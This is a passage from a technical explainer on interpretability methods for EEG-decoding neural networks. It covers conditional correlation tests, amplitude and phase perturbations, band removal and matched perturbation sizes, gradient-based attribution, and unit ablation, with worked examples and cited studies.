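They also trained two copies of a network to recognize melanoma, one starting from random weights and the other from weights learned on ordinary photographs. Both used about 60% of the 12 features tested, but the pretrained network relied more on the lesion's border, while the other relied on dermoscopic structures. A second run from random weights gave similar results, so the difference probably wasn't due to one unusual starting point.

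Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues compared two models that predict from drone images whether cauliflowers are ready to harvest. Both used the diameter of the head, which farmers also use, and the brightness of the image. The original model also used the recording date, but a version with corrected predictions did not. Date and brightness are related, probably because of the weather, so the corrected model's result shows that the test doesn't always flag both of two related features. But with 194 test images, a significant result for one model and a non-significant one for the other is weak evidence that the models differ.

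### From outputs to hidden units

The test also works for a hidden unit if we replace the network's output with the unit's activation. The causal argument stays the same because the network also computes the activation from the input. A positive result shows that the layers up to that unit respond to the feature or something related to it, but not that later layers use the unit.

For an EEG correlation map, we would group the trials by class, subtract each class's average band power and average activation at each time after the cue, and correlate the remaining values. We could estimate the chance level by shuffling whole trials within each class. The within-trial correlations described earlier also remove the class, because the label is constant during a trial, but they keep changes that follow every cue. Subtracting the averages at each time removes those changes too. In the fourth block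 of the deep ConvNet, where the maps looked much like the label maps, this test would show how much correlation remains after removing the influence of the class and the cue.

Researchers apply the same idea to hidden layers during training. The Jena group's *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) penalizes a network if an intermediate layer depends on an unwanted variable among examples of the same class. A penalty on all dependence would also penalize a perfect classifier whenever that variable differs between the classes. Pogodin, Deka and Li (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, developed a version for continuous labels. They use the label to predict the unwanted variable once, before training, then penalize dependence between the learned features and the prediction errors.

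Newer statistical methods could help separate features that correlate within a class. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) presents a test of whether a variable affects the average of one or more responses after accounting for other variables, even many of them. Such a test could relate alpha power to several activations at once while conditioning on the class and on power in other bands. It would still miss effects that leave the averages unchanged, and it couldn't account for unmeasured features. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) takes a more direct approach, in which an AI agent proposes visual attributes that might bias a classifier, then runs experiments to see how differences in the images affect the classifier's output.

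## Changing the input to see whether the network responds

Unlike conditional tests, experiments don't require a measurement of every alternative feature. Researchers can change a feature at random in the recorded signals, run the trained network again and see whether it responds. Random changes can't depend on the class, the cue, drowsiness or any other property of the recording, so a consistent response to them must come from the network.

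### Random changes to amplitude

Schirrmeister and colleagues did this for every training trial of the deep ConvNet.

1. They used a Fourier transform to write the signal at each electrode as a sum of steady waves, each with an amplitude and a phase.
2. They added random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to the amplitudes and kept the phases.
3. They turned the result back into voltages with the inverse transform.
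4. They ran the network on the original and altered trials and recorded how much each class score changed, using the scores before their conversion to probabilities.
5. They repeated this with 400 sets of noise, then correlated the changes in each amplitude with the changes in each score.

The result is a perturbation correlation for every class, electrode and frequency. To see why the method needs so many repetitions, suppose a score responds to small changes roughly linearly. If $\delta_i$ is the noise added to amplitude $i$ and $g_i$ is the score's response to it, then

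$$\Delta s = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}}$$

The squared correlations add up to 1 over all the amplitudes. A trial of 4.5 seconds at 250 readings a second has about 560 frequencies, so the 44 electrodes over the motor cortex alone give about 25,000 amplitudes. If the network used them all equally, each correlation would be only about 0.006. One set of noise for each of about 880 training trials would give a chance level of 0.034, far too high to detect a correlation that small. With 400 sets per trial, the chance level falls to about 0.002, and averaging over the frequencies in a band lowers it further.

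The formula also shows that a perturbation correlation does not measure the absolute size of the network's response. Doubling every $g_i$ would double the response but leave every $r_i$ the same. Researchers need the slope $g_i$ itself to find out how far the score moves.

Even tiny changes can make some networks misclassify an input, so the researchers also measured accuracy on the altered trials. It stayed above 99.5% of the original accuracy for every set of noise and every participant. The network therefore still handled the altered trials normally, but the noise almost never changed a decision. The method measures small shifts in the class scores, and the much larger fall in alpha power during a real movement could have a different effect.

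### Which changes moved the scores

The absolute perturbation correlations, averaged over electrodes and classes, peaked in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. The accuracy of a standard band-power method peaked at similar frequencies when the researchers tested it one band at a time. Raising amplitudes between 20 and 30 Hz increased the score for rest and lowered the scores for the three movements. In the gamma band, raising the amplitude on one side of the head increased the score for the opposite hand. The perturbation results are much better evidence than the activation correlation maps that the deep ConvNet uses band power, because differences between the classes can't produce them.

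One result looks wrong at first. Raising alpha power on the right side of the head increased the score for the right hand, although moving the right hand lowers alpha power on both sides. Schirrmeister and colleagues warn against reading this as a rise in alpha power in the data. They suggest that the network may use one side to cancel noise that both sides share, like the suppressor in the two-channel model. Simply comparing the two sides would have the same effect, as in this invented example:

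| Trial | Alpha power, left side | Alpha power, right side | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Feet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Right hand | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Left hand | 7 | 4 | −3 |

A network that scores the right hand as power on the right minus power on the left classifies these trials correctly. Raising power on the right by 1 raises that score by 1, yet power on the right is lower during right-hand movements (7) than in the other trials (8 on average). A perturbation map therefore shows how the network responds to its input, which can be the opposite of how the brain signal changes during the movement.

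A strong effect can also disappear from the map. If a score is alpha power's deviation from its average multiplied by another feature, raising alpha power increases the score in some trials and lowers it in others, so the correlation over all trials can be zero. Measuring the effect separately in each trial would reveal it, but this would require changing the whole band together, because the effect of a single amplitude is too small to detect in 400 repetitions.

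### Perturbing the signal and watching hidden layers

Hartmann and colleagues applied the method to hidden layers and found that the network stops responding to the phase of gamma, beta and alpha one block at a time. They multiplied each amplitude by a random factor close to 1 instead of adding noise. EEG amplitudes fall steeply with frequency, so noise of a fixed size changes fast rhythms by a larger percentage. If the amplitude is 100 at 10 Hz and 5 at 80 Hz, noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes the first by about 1% and the second by about 20%. The 2017 maps may therefore overstate the importance of gamma compared with alpha.

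For each filter, they averaged the change in activation over all positions in the trial. If a filter responds to one point in the cycle of a 10 Hz wave, a stronger wave makes it more active at the crests and less active at the troughs, so its average hardly changes. A filter that measures the wave's strength regardless of timing changes in the same direction everywhere. A large average change therefore identifies filters that respond to amplitude itself.

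It wouldn't detect a change of phase, which mostly moves the activations earlier or later. To measure sensitivity to phase, the researchers correlated each filter's activations before and after a random phase shift. The activations match less well as the shift grows if the filter is sensitive to phase, and stay almost identical if it isn't. The researchers applied the same shift to all electrodes at each frequency to preserve the relative timing of waves at different electrodes.

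They also fitted waves to the inputs that activated the first block most strongly. In the alpha and beta bands, the waves fell into two groups half a cycle apart, so one group is the other turned upside down. This may help explain how the network computes power without a squaring step. If two filters produce $z$ and $-z$, and a later layer adds the two values after the nonlinear function, the sum is $|z| + e^{-|z|} - 1$, which is about $z^2/2$ for small $z$.

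### When one change is larger than another

Many later studies remove a whole band instead of adding a little noise to it. Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, tested two large pretrained EEG networks and two smaller ones on recognizing six kinds of event in clinical recordings, such as epileptic spikes. They divided the range from 0.1 to 72 Hz into 18 bands about 4 Hz wide and removed one at a time. Without the slowest band, the share of correct answers, averaged over the classes, fell by 9 to 25 percentage points. Most of the other removals made little difference, and one network scored 3 points higher without the alpha band. The researchers concluded that the networks rely on slow brain waves and that the filtering itself did little damage.

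The slowest band may well matter for this task, but EEG is strongest at low frequencies, so removing that band also changes the input more than removing any other band of equal width.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much this can distort a comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of three pretrained networks, then removed either the alpha band (8–12 Hz) or a control band (30–34 Hz) from the recordings. On average across 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed how often the latents were active 7.33 times as much as removing the control band did. But it also changed the signal itself 3 to 8 times as much, depending on the dataset.

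To make the changes equal, they mixed each trial's more heavily altered version with the original $x$:

$$x_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_{\text{removed}}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{small}}}{D_{\text{large}}}}$$

Here $D$ is the summed squared change in voltage divided by the summed squared voltage of the original. On the dataset with the largest imbalance, $\lambda$ for alpha was typically 0.12, so the mixing removed only about an eighth of the alpha wave. The average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and the ratio was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. One of the three networks, which had been pretrained on images and received the EEG as a picture, had an average ratio of 1.02.

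Researchers can define changes of equal size in more than one way. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the original responses by the energy each filter removed, the ratio was 0.28, as if the latents responded less to alpha than to the control band. A researcher who wants to know how much alpha power matters in practice may do better to scale each change to the band's natural variation between trials. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) does something similar by adding oscillations whose strength depends on the recording's power in the same band.

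Changes are easier to match across electrodes. Wang and colleagues added noise to the electrodes over one region, then to the same number of randomly chosen electrodes. With mild noise, one network lost 27.5 points for frontal electrodes and 9.6 for random ones, while another lost 1.8 points for temporal electrodes and 0.7 for random ones. With noise four times as strong, the second network lost about 19 points either way. The loss under heavy noise therefore mostly reflects how easily noise disrupts a network. The region also differed between networks. If the researchers chose the region to which each network was most sensitive, the comparison with random electrodes was slightly unfair.

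Networks that haven't learned the task provide another control. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) repeated its perturbations on networks that classified four kinds of trial at chance level. Silencing one electrode changed the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.71 percentage points in these networks, compared with 5.71 in networks that had learned the task. Removing a narrow frequency band changed it by 0.14 points, compared with 0.41, so about a third of the apparent frequency effect was present even in networks that performed at chance.

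### Signals that no brain would produce

An altered signal may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the network's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats real recordings. The networks in *Beyond Flattened Tokens* receive each trial as half-second patches that start every 50 milliseconds, so most moments appear in ten patches. Blanking one patch leaves the same moments intact in the others, which no real recording could produce. It also removes very little information, which may be why its average effect was only 0.56 points.

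Randomizing the phases can also change the timing between electrodes, which is a less obvious problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the phases of the signals while keeping the power at every electrode. Performance fell for all four pretrained networks on all four datasets, and the researchers concluded that the networks use the precise timing of the signal. But according to their formula, every electrode gets the same new phases, so waves that were out of step across the scalp become synchronized.

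If two electrodes record opposite waves of height 1, the difference between them is a wave of height 2. Giving both waves the same phase makes the difference zero, even though the power at each electrode is unchanged. A network that measured only the power of this difference would fail on the altered signals, even though it doesn't use timing. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the same random shift to the existing phases at every electrode.

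Some features can't change by themselves. If alpha makes up half of the total power and beta a fifth, removing alpha raises beta's share from 0.2 to 0.4. A network that uses beta's share will respond, even if it doesn't otherwise use alpha. More generally, no experiment can change a band's share of the total while holding both the band's power and the total constant.

Timing is another difficulty because each wave in a Fourier transform lasts for the whole trial. Changing a wave's amplitude makes the rhythm stronger or weaker throughout, but in a real movement, alpha power falls soon after the cue. The transform represents that fall through the amplitudes and phases of many neighbouring frequencies, and independent noise doesn't reproduce it. Researchers could instead scale the band's voltages by a curve that falls and recovers as the real rhythm does.

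Changing one electrode at a time is equally artificial, because a source in the brain reaches many electrodes at once. Researchers can make a more natural change by estimating how strongly the source's signal reaches each electrode and altering all the electrodes in those proportions. Trying both methods is useful because they can give different results, as in the heartbeat example.

### Gradients

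A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes. A single backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs at once. In the formula for perturbation correlations, $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to an amplitude, so for very small noise, the 400 repetitions estimate something that can be computed directly from the network's equations. Larger perturbations are still useful because a gradient doesn't show how the output responds to a large change in the input.

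Explanation tools usually compute gradients with respect to the voltages. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) points out that the resulting scores refer to electrodes and time points, while the clinical phenomena of interest are more often rhythms. These scores can hide a rhythm. For example, a unit might compute alpha power as $u^2+v^2$, where $u$ is the alpha wave and $v$ is its copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is $2u$, which is positive at the crests and negative at the troughs. This gradient averages to zero over trials with different timing, although the unit depends only on alpha power. The gradient with respect to the amplitude $A$ is $2A$, which is never negative, so it does not cancel in the average.

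Multiplying the gradient by the input also solves this problem, since $2u \times u = 2u^2$. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* compared seven methods on EEG networks. Plain gradients did no better than random scores in most conditions, while gradient × input and three related methods did much better, perhaps partly for this reason. Deleting the inputs that these four methods scored highest brought the probability of the predicted class below 0.2 with less than a tenth of the data removed.

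Deleting part of an input perturbs it, so deletion tests share the weaknesses of other perturbation methods. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that, for image classifiers, these tests often fail to distinguish valid explanations from random ones. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* avoided the problem by testing twelve methods on simulated signals, where the researchers knew which feature the network could learn from.

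Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same network. *EEG-Xplain* used six methods to rank electrodes by importance and compared each ranking with the effect of masking one electrode at a time. The tests included two pretrained networks that distinguish people with depression from healthy people. One of the methods, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path from a neutral signal to the real one. On trials from healthy people, its ranking correlated with the masking effects at 0.98 for one network and 0.53 for the other, so a method that works well on one network may not work as well on another. On the same trials, the ranking from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight a layer's activations, correlated at about −0.3 for both networks.

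In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradients with GradCAM on two kinds of network, trained to identify from EEG which picture a person saw or whether a sound had played. The two methods highlighted different moments and electrodes. The researchers judged GradCAM more interpretable because its maps resembled the recorded EEG more closely. Such maps may be easier for neuroscientists to read, but resemblance is poor evidence that a map describes the network, because a method that returned the EEG unchanged would score perfectly for any network, trained or not.

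Gradient-based maps can still suggest what to perturb. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. They first trained an existing pretrained network to detect heartbeats in EEG, and the method correctly highlighted the electrode nearest the heart. They then examined networks that had learned to tell left-fist from right-fist movements, real or imagined.

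Only two of the five networks trained in the standard way generalized well to new people, with accuracy above 70%. In many of the unsuccessful networks, the maps highlighted electrodes near the eyes. The targets had appeared on the left or right of the screen, so the networks had probably learned from eye movements. Even the successful networks relied on electrodes closer to the brain areas for eye movement than to those for the hand. To test whether the networks depend on eye movement, researchers could remove eye signals from the test data or show every target in the centre of the screen.

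### Switching off units

Changing the input shows whether a feature affects a unit, but not whether later layers use that unit. To test this, researchers can set the unit's activation to a fixed value and run the rest of the network. Zero is a common choice, but it can be misleading. If a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they have never received. The unit's average activation is usually safer than zero, and its activation from another trial is safer than the average.

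A null result is again ambiguous. If two units are exact copies and the next layer takes the larger of the two values, switching off either unit alone changes nothing, but switching off both could ruin the output. Researchers should also test similar units together for this reason.

Combining the two interventions can show whether a feature acts through a particular unit. Suppose raising alpha power increases a class score by 2. If the researcher makes the same change while holding one unit at its original activation, and the score rises by only 0.5, the change in that unit accounts for the other 1.5. If the score still rises by 2, the network must be responding to alpha power by another route, even if the unit's activation correlates closely with alpha power.

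### Reading correlations and perturbations together

Cao and colleagues took the latents that were most selective for the removal of alpha and correlated their activity with alpha power in unaltered trials. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other latents that were about equally active. It was higher for the selected latents in all 27 combinations, but both figures are small and the signs of the correlations were mixed, so most of the selected latents were not simple detectors of alpha power. The researchers also selected the latents before matching the sizes of the changes, so some may have been selected because they react to any large change.

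The correlation in the table is between a feature and an activation or output in real recordings. The effect is how much that activation or output changes when a researcher changes only the feature.

| Correlation | Perturbation effect | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network responds to the feature, and the response is visible in real recordings | Whether an equally large change to another feature has the same effect and, for a hidden unit, whether switching it off changes the output |
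| High | Low | The feature varies with something else the network uses, such as another band or the class | Whether the change was too small, or its effects cancelled out across trials |
| Low | High | The feature is a suppressor, or other features offset its effect in real recordings | Whether the altered signals are realistic, and whether the relation is curved |
| Low | Low | The network makes little use of the feature in this form | Whether another form of the feature, a group of units or a larger change gives a different result |
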